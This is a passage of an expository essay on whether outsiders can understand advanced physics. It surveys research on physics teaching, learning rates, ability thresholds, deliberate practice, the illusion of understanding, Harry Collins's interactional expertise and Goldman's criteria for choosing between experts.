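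Hake (2001), in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, made up a question similar to the real ones to keep those confidential. A student lifts a brick straight up on her palm at a constant speed. Is the force from her hand less than, equal to or greater than the brick's weight? Many people choose "greater" because they think the upward force must be larger if the brick is going up. But by Newton's laws an unbalanced force would make the brick speed up or slow down, so at constant speed the two forces are equal. The mistaken belief that motion needs an unbalanced force is a reasonable summary of daily life, where friction stops most things soon after people stop pushing them.

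Students can learn the correct words without giving up a mistaken belief. Hestenes reported in 1998 that nearly 80% of students starting an introductory college course could state Newton's third law, that every force has an equal and opposite one. Fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end of the course.

Hake collected scores from before and after 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students, using the inventory or an earlier version of it. Because classes started at different levels, he calculated how much of the possible improvement each one achieved:

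gain = (final average − initial average) / (100 − initial average)

A class that rises from 44% to 63% has improved by 19 points out of a possible 56, a gain of 0.34. The 14 courses that relied on lectures, set laboratory exercises and routine problems had an average gain of 0.23. In the other 48, students spent time on activities and discussions that gave them immediate feedback, and the average gain was 0.48. An earlier study at Arizona State University found that four professors with very different lecturing styles all produced about the same improvement, so dull lecturing probably wasn't the only reason for the lecture courses' low gains.

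Hake couldn't assign students to courses at random, and he acknowledged that teachers were more likely to send him good results. Seven of the interactive courses did about as badly as the lecture courses. Von Korff, Archibeque and colleagues later combined published results from about 600 classes and 45,000 students in *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (2016) and confirmed the advantage of interactive teaching. Neither class size nor average starting score affected the gain. They too found wide variation within each method and could not rule out selective publication, although at least one published result showed lower scores at the end of the course than at the start.

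Some researchers see everyday beliefs as more than obstacles. Students often say that a force pushes a moving pendulum along its path, even when nothing could be supplying one. In *Impetus-Like Reasoning as Continuous with Newtonian Physics*, Robertson, Goodhew and Scherr argue that such thinking is continuous with Newton's physics. Their argument has some merit, because the moving pendulum does have momentum, which points along its path. A teacher might get further by helping students rename the idea than by telling them to drop it.

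### Physicists in a brain scanner

Everyday experience offers much less to build on for the concepts of modern physics. In *The neuroscience of advanced scientific concepts*, Mason, Schumacher and Just (2021) used brain scans to study how ten physics professors at Carnegie Mellon University, all men, represent these concepts. Each professor went through a list of 45 terms six times, including "torque", "fermion" and "dark matter". He saw each term for four seconds and thought about properties of it that he had written down beforehand.

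A computer program learned each professor's patterns of brain activity from four of the six rounds, then used the other two to rank the 45 terms from most to least likely. The right term came about eleventh on average, compared with about twenty-third for guessing. When the program had learned only from the other nine men, the right term came about fourteenth, so the professors' brains responded to the same concept in partly similar ways. The team's article for general readers, *Ancient brains learn new tricks*, reports 70% accuracy on a related test, compared with 50% by chance. That figure is also a measure of ranking, not of how often the program named the right concept.

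Mason and colleagues concluded that the patterns reflect four features of a concept: whether it has a measurable size, whether it is tied to a mathematical formula, whether it involves repetition, as waves do, and whether it belongs to classical or later physics. They derived these features from the three professors whose scans the program read best, then found them again in the full group. Six other physicists rated the concepts on each feature. Their ratings matched the scans well for measurability, with a correlation of 0.74, but only weakly for the distinction between classical and later physics, at 0.35. The researchers also proposed what kinds of reasoning the newer concepts require, based partly on which brain regions were active. They acknowledge that this inference can be uncertain, since one region may serve many tasks.

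The scanning result most relevant to training comes from comparing the professors with nine students from an earlier study, using 15 basic concepts such as force and gravity. A program for telling the groups apart correctly identified all ten professors but only five of the students. The four students it misclassified as professors had all gone on to graduate programmes, while the five it identified correctly were undergraduates. This pattern is consistent with training gradually changing how people represent even elementary ideas. But the comparison included only nineteen people, and the professors probably differed from the undergraduates in age as well as knowledge. Mason and colleagues didn't follow anyone through their training or scan people who had never studied physics. Larger samples are possible, since *Brain activity links performance in science reasoning with conceptual approach*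 reports scans of 107 undergraduates answering questions adapted from the Force Concept Inventory. For now, the scans are much weaker evidence about what training does than the chess and sorting experiments.

### What a speaker cannot hand over

If Chase and Simon are right about labels, a label is useful only to someone who already has the pattern it refers to. A physicist can teach a stranger the words "gauge field" in a few seconds and add a comparison that may convey the gist. But the stranger now has one more item to keep in mind, whereas for the physicist the words replace dozens of items. Two specialists can communicate with such labels because both built the patterns years ago. This would explain why, as Thurston observed, one specialist can often explain a new theorem to another in minutes, while the audience at a general talk is soon lost.

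Defining the technical terms in the statement of the Yang–Mills problem wouldn't be enough for an untrained listener to understand it. There are ten such terms, and he could keep only about five new items in mind at once. Most of the definitions would also contain further terms he didn't know.

People seem to build chunks mainly by working problems, getting some wrong and finding out why. Some people do this faster than others. Even in the interactive courses in Hake's survey, students made only about half the possible gain, on questions that many physics teachers consider too easy for an exam.

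## Is the barrier training or ability?

Some students make little progress even in good introductory courses, and the courses leading to Yang–Mills theory get harder from there. A person might fail to finish them because she can't learn some step however long she works at it, or because she could learn every step but would need more years than she has. More time and better teaching would help only in the second case. People who say "I could never learn that" seldom make clear which they mean.

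Young (2024), who writes about how people learn, describes research suggesting that students hardly vary in how fast they learn and differ mostly in what they already know. He had previously argued that people differ mainly in speed, contrary to the common belief that some people could not become physicists because they would hit a limit on how much they can learn.

An exam mark can't show whether a student lacks training or ability. He might score 50% because he knew little when the course began, because he learns slowly, or because he will never understand the material. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to test the same student repeatedly as he learns.

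### Where students start and how fast they improve

Computer tutoring programs make such measurements automatically. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) used 27 datasets from tutoring programs, online courses and educational games. These contained 1.3 million attempts at problems by nearly 7,000 learners, from elementary school to college. The subjects included fractions, geometry, English, Chinese vocabulary and computer science.

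Each dataset divided its subject into small skills, and the researchers looked at whether a student solved each successive problem on a skill at the first try. They then described the student's progress by a straight line, with a starting level and a slope:

log-odds of a correct answer = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) × T

T is the number of times the student has already practised the skill. The first bracket is the starting level and the second is the learning rate. In each bracket, the first term is the value for a typical student, the term with i adjusts it for the particular student, and the term with k for the particular skill.

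If p is the chance of a correct answer, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.39 when p is 80%. On this scale a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%, because improvement is harder when few mistakes are left.

*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical student got 65% of problems right at the first opportunity, gained about 0.09 log-odds with each attempt and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%. The table shows how far students differed from these figures.

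| How students differ | Attempts to reach 80%, 25th percentile | Attempts to reach 80%, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| In starting level | About 13 | About 4 |
| In learning rate | About 8 | About 7 |

A student with a poor start needed nine more attempts than one with a good start, while a slow learner needed only one more than a fast learner. Learning rates varied about seven times as much between skills as between students.

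Koedinger and colleagues concluded that gaps in achievement come from differences in the opportunity to learn. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, Koedinger tells students, "No matter who you are, you can do it". His co-author Paulo Carvalho adds that all the data came from systems with good conditions for learning, where students answer questions and get immediate feedback. The interactive physics courses that did well in Hake's survey offered much the same conditions.

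Benjamin Bloom suggested in the 1970s that students would learn at about the same rate in an ideal environment, but early tests found substantial differences, according to *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, 2024). The three researchers repeated the newer analysis with over 15,000 American students who had used a tutoring program called MATHia for six topics in school geometry. Starting levels again varied widely, and learning rates varied much less. The researchers work for the company that makes MATHia, so they have an interest in showing that extra practice with it closes gaps. But they openly acknowledge that they covered only a handful of topics, and their estimates of the average starting level were so uncertain that they wrote "all is not well" with the model when applied to their data.

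*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* describes a similar pattern in chemistry, a subject closer to physics. It draws on 612,000 student interactions with an online general chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students with weak mathematics started behind on the mathematical topics, but they improved with practice at nearly the same rate as everyone else. So their difficulty seems to come mainly from what they had not learned earlier.

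All these results concern school and introductory college skills, most of which a student can master in about a dozen attempts. Only one of the 27 datasets covered physics, with 104 college students and 12 skills. The 2023 paper extrapolates from these results when it claims that people with good conditions and enough practice "will master advanced level calculus", though this may be true. Following a research paper means combining hundreds of skills in one argument, and none of the datasets tested anything like that.

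### The first ten attempts

Lee and colleagues obtained 26 of the 27 datasets and closely reproduced the original results. They then asked whether the small spread in learning rates depended on how much each student had practiced. Some students had attempted a skill only a few times and others several hundred times. Many tutoring programs let students move on once they have mastered a skill, so struggling students leave longer records than fast learners. In one college dataset, the 16% of records with more than ten attempts supplied 80% of the data.

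People usually improve quickly at first and then level off. If a student improves for ten attempts and stays at the same level for the next hundred, a straight line fitted to all 110 attempts will be nearly flat and hide how fast she learned. Some students also practise for a long time without improving at all, which researchers call wheel-spinning.

Lee and colleagues therefore kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The spread in learning rates then grew in 18 of the 20 datasets they could use, and the median increase was 118%. The spread in starting levels hardly changed. They also analysed short and long records separately in the nine datasets that had enough of both, and learning rates varied more among the short records in all nine. In one high school geometry dataset, the standard deviation was 0.103 log-odds per attempt for short records and 0.014 for long ones.

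The spread that grew by 118% was small to begin with, with a standard deviation of about 0.025 around a typical learning rate of 0.09. A student one standard deviation above average therefore improved about 1.8 times as fast per attempt as a student one standard deviation below. With the ten-attempt limit, the ratio is about 2.5. Both ratios are rough because they combine medians from slightly different sets of data, but even the smaller one is a large difference for learning rates described as astonishingly regular.

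Lee and colleagues regard the real spread in students' learning rates as unknown and do not claim to have shown that it is large. The first ten attempts are not necessarily a truer measure than the whole record, and the researchers did not test why the estimates changed. One possibility they raise is cumulative advantage, in which students differ in both starting level and speed, and the two differences build on each other as students learn.

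Skycak separately objects in *Critique of Paper* that Koedinger and colleagues measured learning during practice, which comes after a text or lecture has introduced the topic. If one student learns much more from the lecture than another, the model counts the difference as starting knowledge. Skycak illustrates this with two students from the middle of the paper's range. One starts at 75% and reaches 80% after three or four problems, while the other starts at 55% and needs 13 problems to get there. Their gains in log-odds per problem are 0.08 and 0.09, so by this measure the second student learned slightly faster.

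Skycak, who has taught accelerated mathematics to schoolchildren in Pasadena, California, compares five of them with a boy he mentored. The five worked through about 4,000 calculus problems and averaged 3.6 out of 5 on an exam that American schoolchildren can take for university credit. The boy did about 400 problems, talked with Skycak for an hour a week for a year, and got a 5. Skycak picked the example to make a point, so it is weak evidence of how common such children are. The boy had also already spent three years talking about mathematics with him, but it is hard to explain a tenfold difference in practice by starting knowledge alone.

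The same class is also evidence that training matters. Skycak describes the five as about as gifted as children in a typical honours class. In three years, with one class period a day, they went from the beginnings of algebra through a calculus course that most students take at the end of school, if they take it at all. With good teaching, ordinary able children could evidently go much faster than schools usually take them, but these five did not all get equally far in the time. Two got full marks on the exam and two got only a 2.

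### Eight A grades in sixteen courses

Some of the most direct evidence that ability is a barrier in physics comes from the University of Oregon. In *Data Mining the University*, Hsu and Schombert (2010) compared 4,420 graduates' grades in advanced courses with their scores on the SAT, a US university admissions test. In most subjects, some students with low scores got excellent grades. But in physics and mathematics, no student who scored below about 600 out of 800 on the mathematics section averaged 3.5 (roughly equal numbers of A and B grades), which is about what doctoral programmes typically require. Hsu and Schombert estimated that a score of 600 placed a student above about 75% of test-takers and perhaps 85% of the whole population.

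They rightly called this "modest evidence" of a threshold. The sample had only 77 physics graduates and 60 mathematics graduates, whose average scores were already around 650. Students who do badly in these subjects often switch to another, so few low scorers remained.

To get round this problem, Hsu and Schombert (2010), in *Nonlinear Psychometric Thresholds for Physics and Mathematics*, used 826 term grades from a year-long introductory physics course that many students take before they leave the subject. The average grades again suggested a threshold just below 600, but the chance of getting an A in any one term rose smoothly with the test score.

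They explained how a smooth rise can produce a threshold. A physics student heading for a doctorate takes at least 16 terms of advanced courses and needs about eight A grades to average above 3.5. If the chance of an A is p in every course, and the result in one course does not affect the others, the chance of at least eight is

P = Σ C(16, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁶⁻ᵏ, added up from k = 8 to k = 16

where C(16, k) is the number of ways to choose which k courses get the A grades. The results change much faster than p does.

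| Chance of an A in each course | Chance of at least 8 in 16 courses |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 40% | 28% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 86% |

A student with a 30% chance of an A in each course is 1.5 times as likely to get an A in any one course as a student with a 20% chance, but about ten times as likely to get eight of them. A small disadvantage in each course can therefore keep nearly everyone in a group out of graduate school, even if nothing about how students think changes at a score of 600.

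The calculation probably makes the threshold look too sharp. Hsu and Schombert regard their results as upper limits, partly because they used the highest values of p that fitted their data. But they assume that everyone with a similar test score has the same chance of an A. If half of a low-scoring group never got an A and the other half had a 40% chance in each course, the average chance would still be 20%, but 14% of the group would get eight A grades instead of 1%. Some such difference is likely, since Hsu and Schombert suggest that students with the same score vary in how hard they work.

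The threshold also depends on how much time students get. A student with a 30% chance of an A in each course would have a 51% chance if she could take every course twice and keep the better grade, assuming her chance was the same on both attempts. Her chance of at least eight As would rise from 7% to about 63%. She would need up to twice as long, and most universities would not let her do it. Retaking a course would not help if she had missed an A because of something she could never understand.

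A student who gets a B in quantum mechanics may still be able to follow the subject. Hsu and Schombert measured who was likely to qualify for a doctoral programme at one university, at its normal pace. Their data support the claim that students with low scores seldom get that far in the years available, but not that they could never learn the subject.

Hsu and Schombert also leave open whether the score measures preparation or general ability. If it measures preparation, they suggest, students below 600 might benefit from a gap year or summer programme on basic mathematics. If it measures general ability, even the most determined student below about the 85th percentile would be unlikely to master undergraduate physics.

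Either training or ability could explain why SAT scores were stable. Students who retook the test improved by only 20 to 30 points per section, and SAT scores correlated at 0.75 with scores on a test for graduate school taken years later. Training could produce this stability because students who are ahead in mathematics at 17 tend to go on studying it. School grades, which reflect years of work as well as ability, predicted advanced physics grades almost as well as the SAT did, with a correlation of 0.37 compared with 0.40 for the SAT. Hsu and Schombert say that answering the question requires data on what happens when low-scoring students get intensive help.

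### Practice and early talent

Researchers who study experts have had a similar dispute. In 1993 Anders Ericsson and his colleagues argued that differences in deliberate practice largely account for differences in performance, and that innate talent is not needed to explain why great performers are rare. Deliberate practice is work designed to improve performance, so playing for pleasure does not count. They had found that the best young musicians had practised alone for an average of about 10,000 hours by early adulthood, thousands of hours more than less accomplished ones.

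Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald combined 88 studies to calculate how much of the variance in people's performance was associated with differences in practice, and they report the results in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020). If the share were 100%, you could work out how good people were from their hours of practice alone. By their corrected figures, practice accounted for 14% of the variance overall. The share was 24% in games, 23% in music and 20% in sports, but only 5% in education and 1% in the professions.

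Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies because they did not meet his criteria for deliberate practice. Hambrick and colleagues reply that he had earlier cited several of them to support his own view. They also document that his definition changed, for example on whether a teacher has to design the practice. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, a reply from Ericsson's side, cites another analysis that applied stricter criteria and found that practice accounted for over 50% of the variance after adjusting for measurement error. Even if that figure is right, people who practise the same amount can reach quite different levels.

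These percentages describe differences between people, so they don't measure how much anyone learned by practising. If everyone in a class practised for exactly 1,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, although they might have learned everything they knew that way. Hambrick and colleagues accept that nobody becomes an expert without training and that training can have huge effects. They mention a college student who could remember about seven random digits at first and 79 after more than 200 hours of practice, so his first attempt understated his limits by a factor of about eleven.

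The 5% for education may understate how much study matters in a subject like physics. Students who find a course hard often have to study longer to pass it, while those who find it easy can stop early. Hours and grades could then be almost unrelated even if every hour of study helped.

People can reach the same high standard at very different speeds. In a survey of 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires, the players who had become masters estimated that they had needed between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of deliberate practice. At three hours a day, the fastest would have become a master in under three years and the slowest in more than 21. If the slowest had stopped after ten years, he might well have concluded that he lacked the talent. The figures rely on memory, though, and we can't tell from the survey how many of the other members would have become masters if they had kept going.

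Other researchers have identified talented children and followed them over time. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth began in 1971 and has tracked over 5,000 people, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. The researchers found most of them by giving the SAT to children of about 12 or 13, several years before students normally take it. An easier test would not have separated the very best from the merely good, because all of them would have scored close to full marks.

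In *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, Lubinski, Benbow and Kell reported on two groups from the study after four decades. The participants had published 7,572 refereed articles and 85 books and obtained 681 patents, and 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. That is a remarkable record for people chosen by a test in childhood. Still, about 96% did not have such a post, in many cases presumably because they wanted to do something else.

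Lubinski and Benbow (2021) argue that differences in ability still matter within the top 1%, provided that the test is hard enough to detect them and the achievements are rare enough. They divided over 2,300 participants, all in the top 1%, into four groups by their scores at 13 and compared what they had achieved decades later. Psychologists have sometimes suggested instead that ability stops mattering above a certain level.

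This is good evidence that early mathematical talent helps people contribute to a field, but much weaker evidence about who could understand it. The study compared only very able people and included no children with average scores. A score at 13 also doesn't measure ability alone, because parents or teachers had probably taught some of the children well beyond the usual curriculum.

### Small differences over a long chain

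Most of these studies measured one skill, one course or one degree, but someone who wants to read about Yang–Mills theory has to get through about eight groups of courses, most of which depend on earlier ones. Small differences between students can grow a good deal along the way.

Even if everyone improved equally with each attempt, differences in starting level alone could produce large differences in the time students need to master a course. In the data of Koedinger and colleagues, a student who started at a low level needed about 13 attempts to master a skill, and one who started at a high level needed about four. If a course contained 1,000 such skills and each attempt took three minutes, the first student would need about 650 hours of practice and the second about 200.

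Differences in speed could add to this. A typical student takes about ten years to complete the eight groups of courses. A student who needs 10% longer for each takes about 11 years, which is hardly a barrier. But a student who has only half learned calculus has to relearn parts of it while studying electromagnetism, which leaves less time for the new material. If delays compound in this way, a student who needs 10% more than the usual time for the first course would need 21% more for the second, and so on.

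| Extra time for the first course | Total if the delay stays the same | Total if the delay compounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10% | 11 years | About 16 years |
| 20% | 12 years | About 25 years |

A student who began algebra at 12 and needed 25 years would finish at 37. She would have learned everything the typical student had learned by 22, but very few people could study for that long. Nobody has measured how much delays compound, and they may compound less than this example assumes, since later courses also give students a chance to fill earlier gaps.

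Schools and universities usually fix the length of a course and let students learn different amounts. Suppose one student learns 95% of what the next course requires and another learns 85%, and each can build only on what he learned in the course before. After eight courses, the first has 66% of what he needs and the second has 27%. In any single course, the first would look excellent and the second good. By the end, the second would probably feel that he had reached the limit of his ability, even though much of his trouble came from gaps he never had time to fill.

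Many tutoring programs instead keep students on a skill until they have mastered it, however long that takes. So the evidence from tutoring is useful even if Lee and colleagues are right to doubt that students learn at nearly equal rates. A slow learner who can still master each skill needs more time, but she need not have gaps in her understanding. Some students wheel-spin, practicing a skill without mastering it, though they may need a different explanation or an earlier course rather than more of the same practice.

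Quantum field theory is surely out of reach for some people, such as those with severe intellectual disabilities, however long they study. Nobody knows whether it is out of reach for most people. To find out, researchers would have to take adults with ordinary test scores, teach them well for as long as they needed, and see how many reached the end of the list. None of the studies described here did anything close to that, but they do show that people differ a great deal in what they already know and in how much practice they need.

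Those differences may still decide whether an adult with a job can finish the training. Someone who can study for five hours a week has about 260 hours a year. At that pace, a typical student would need 19 years to finish courses that take 5,000 hours. A student who needs 50% more time would take 29 years, so one who started at 40 would finish at 69.

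## How far can an outsider get without the training?

People who can't spend ten years on physics courses can still read popular books, look things up on the internet or get to know some physicists. They can also try to work out which physicist to believe when physicists disagree about something that matters to them.

### What an analogy leaves out

Popular accounts of Einstein's theory of gravity often compare space to a rubber sheet. A heavy ball, which stands for the Sun, dents the sheet, and a marble rolling past curves around the ball as a planet curves around the Sun. A reader who remembers this comparison has the gist of the theory, which is that a mass changes the shape of the space around it and other things move according to that shape.

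But suppose he uses the sheet to work out the length of Jupiter's year, knowing that Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. On a tightly stretched sheet, every circle of rubber around the ball supports the same weight, and a circle twice as large needs only half the slope. A marble's acceleration towards the ball is therefore proportional to 1/r, where r is its distance from the middle. To stay in a circle at speed v, the marble needs an acceleration of v²/r, so v must be the same at every distance. A marble 5.2 times as far out has 5.2 times as far to travel at the same speed, so he would conclude that Jupiter's year lasts 5.2 Earth years. It actually lasts 11.9, because the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance, so Jupiter moves more slowly than the Earth as well as having further to go.

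The popular account doesn't warn the reader about this mistake. A writer could add a note about Jupiter, but the sheet is misleading on many other questions. It can't explain why a dropped apple falls, for example, because marbles roll into the dent only if ordinary gravity is already pulling them down. In Einstein's theory the apple falls mainly because time passes very slightly more slowly nearer the ground, and the sheet represents only space. Physicists can use the equations to find where the comparison fails, but popular accounts usually leave the equations out.

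### Overrating one's own understanding

The reader may not notice that anything is missing, because people often think they understand things better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this with everyday objects in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to explain the objects.

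Study participants overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works probably wants to connect a phone to it, and may feel they understand the speaker once they can do that.

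Later experiments support the original finding. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the same illusion about devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. People may therefore learn something general from a failed explanation, perhaps that their standard for understanding was too low.

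Easy science articles can also make readers trust their own judgement more. Lisa Scharrer and three colleagues at the University of Münster gave people articles written for the public and articles written for experts. The 73 participants were Germans with varied education and an average age of 34, according to Fradera's report on the study for the British Psychological Society. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* reports that participants trusted their own judgement more after the popular articles and were less keen to consult someone who knew more. After the expert articles, they were less likely to make a firm recommendation.

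Scharrer and her colleagues call this the "easiness effect" in *When science becomes too easy*. Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* objects that the sample of 73 people was small, which leaves the size of the effect uncertain. Some of the extra confidence may also have been reasonable, since people presumably understood more of the popular articles. But a reader who has understood a whole article may wrongly think he has understood the whole subject. Nautilus' *A little bit of science knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2023) describes later research that also linked a little scientific knowledge to overconfidence.

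### Half an hour with a search engine

Internet access may add to the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may mistake being able to look something up easily, with a search engine or an AI, for knowing it. How much they can actually look up depends on the question.

In 2023 researchers released GPQA, 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry had written to be hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent over 30 minutes on average. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed.

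Each question had four options, so guessing alone would give 25%. If a person knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, the expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)/4

By this formula, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%. These figures are rough because people who don't know an answer can often rule out one or two options. Still, skilled scientists who searched for half an hour found very little of what the specialists knew.

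The specialists chose questions that are hard to answer with a web search, so the results don't apply to the many questions that a quick search can answer. The outsiders also had no access to the AI models of 2026. GPT-4 scored 39% on the 198 hardest questions when GPQA came out, and later models have done much better. An outsider who copied a current model's answers would probably beat the outsiders' 34% easily, but still couldn't tell which answers were wrong. This is partly why researchers use skilled outsiders as stand-ins for people who oversee AI systems.

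### A sociologist among physicists

Years of conversation can take an outsider much further than half an hour of searching. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, first interviewed physicists who study gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory predicts, in 1972. For about ten years from the mid-1990s, he spent more time with them than with other sociologists and went to nearly all their conferences. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, recalls talking physics with them over coffee, lunch and dinner. He could not do a calculation, contribute to their papers or help build a detector, but he could hold his own in these conversations, an ability he named interactional expertise.

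*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) prints part of an argument from 2000 that shows how an outsider's expertise differs from having read a good book. Barry Barish was the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves with lasers that measure tiny changes in the length of two four-kilometre arms. Collins, relying on a critic from inside the project, told him that physicists needed to research unwanted noise in such instruments further. Barish answered that they had already reduced the noise enough in a prototype with 40-metre arms. He said the full-sized detectors' arms, a hundred times longer, would provide the rest of the sensitivity they needed.

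Collins challenges readers who have followed this to work out what he said next. Most would probably be stuck, even though Barish's point is easy to follow. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more laser light into the instrument. It had not, but the full-sized detectors would need it, so they might have sources of noise that nobody could have found in the prototype. Barish agreed that this was possible but said such noise would take hard work to deal with and was not a fundamental problem.

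Collins took a formal test in 2006. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, and Collins and a second physicist from the field each answered them. Nine other specialists read the answers and tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't tell, and two picked Collins as the physicist. Collins and Evans acknowledge that the rules banned mathematical questions and that the answers had to be edited to remove obvious signs of style. The test therefore measured how well Collins could discuss the physics in words. The same rules would leave out much more of Yang–Mills theory, where much of the argument is mathematical.

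By 2015 Collins was going to only about one meeting a year, and he took another test to see how far his expertise had faded. He answered eight questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. The markers received the answers in random order and gave each one 1 to 4 points, for a maximum total of 32.

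| Who answered | Average marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | From two social scientists who knew Collins's work | From two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The gravitational-wave physicists gave Collins almost as many marks as they gave one another. The astronomers and astrophysicists scored only slightly higher than the social scientists, although one of the astronomers had attended gravitational-wave seminars for years and sat on committees that reviewed the field. Only nine people answered the questions, but the gap between Collins and the astronomers is large.

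Collins's expertise had faded in ways that the total doesn't show. One question asked why physicists might build a detector underground. He thought the main reason was that wind changes the density of the air and so changes its gravitational pull on the mirrors, and he marked the physicists down for giving a different answer. His answer would have been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that this effect was small and that tiny ripples in the ground were a more serious problem.

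Collins could catch up on technical points like this in a short conversation. He found it much harder to rebuild his knowledge of the people. In the two days after LIGO first detected a gravitational wave, in September 2015, he saved emails from 45 members of the project. He roughly knew 20 of them, and he thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. Without knowing who was usually right and who often had strange ideas, he couldn't judge how seriously to take each message.

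Collins needed nearly a decade of close contact with physicists before he passed the first test, about as long as it takes to complete the courses that lead to Yang–Mills theory. He learned to discuss one branch of physics and would have had to start again to learn another.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Nobody can do this for every subject, so people need some way to choose between experts whose work they can't judge. Choosing by what the experts write isn't easy. The two social scientists who didn't know Collins's work gave all four groups between 17 and 20 marks.

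Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments that each expert offers
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A dispute about gravitational waves is a good test of how useful these are. The physicist Joseph Weber had claimed since the late 1960s to have detected the waves with large metal bars, but other physicists didn't accept his results. In 1992 he wrote to his representatives in Congress about a new theory of how sensitive the bars were. If he was right, LIGO's much more expensive kind of detector would be a waste of money. Suppose a congresswoman with no training in physics had to decide whether to believe him.

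An outsider could not have judged Weber's theory herself. But Goldman argues that a novice can learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert has an answer to every objection and her rival doesn't, she probably knows more. This could have misled an outsider in Weber's case. When Weber and a colleague published another paper in 1996, Collins asked physicists around the field about it and found that nobody but himself had read it. They no longer thought Weber was worth answering, but an outsider might easily have taken their silence to mean that they had no answer.

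The congresswoman could also have counted experts, and nearly all of them were against Weber. Goldman uses probability to explain when numbers matter. Suppose X and Y are experts who both believe a claim H. The strength of the evidence from X's opinion is

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

To include Y's opinion, the novice multiplies this by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

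If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when it is true, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Suppose a novice thinks H is as likely to be true as false, and X is four times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. Learning that X believes H raises the novice's probability to 80%. If a second, equally reliable expert independently reaches the same view, the probability rises to 94%, but the agreement of a hundred blind followers of X leaves it at 80%.

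Weber's critics were at least partly independent, because several groups had built their own bars in the 1970s and had not found the signals he reported. This was probably the best evidence available to the congresswoman. Weber could still have replied that their bars didn't work properly. The *Annotated bibliography* (2023) of work on the philosophy of astrophysics summarises this kind of difficulty, which Collins calls the experimenter's regress. At the frontier, scientists can sometimes check a result only by asking whether the apparatus works, and can check the apparatus only by asking whether it gives the right result.

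Weber's qualifications would not have helped an outsider much, since he was a professor who had pioneered the field. His poor reputation among other specialists added little evidence beyond their disagreement with him. Goldman treats ratings and qualifications as a form of agreement among experts.

An expert's interests can be very informative. Goldman cites research finding that, among studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But both sides in the Weber dispute had a strong interest, since Weber was defending his life's work and LIGO's supporters wanted to build machines that cost over a hundred million dollars.

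Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be easy for anyone to check later. Most people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who keeps getting these predictions right must know something others don't.

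In 1992, however, neither side had made a detection that other physicists accepted. The congresswoman would have had to wait until 2015 for LIGO's first one, and an ordinary person couldn't see that for herself the way she could see an eclipse. A more convincing test came in 2017, when data from LIGO and a European detector showed roughly where in the sky two neutron stars had collided. Astronomers pointed telescopes there and found a new source of light.

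So she would have done best to believe the majority of specialists, mainly because some of them had tried to find Weber's signals and failed. Collins reaches much the same practical conclusion, that decision-makers in a democracy have to rely on mainstream scientific institutions.

### Does choosing an expert take expertise?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are relevant and that people use them. But he argues that a novice can't use them reliably in the difficult cases where she most needs them, because doing so takes the expertise she lacks.

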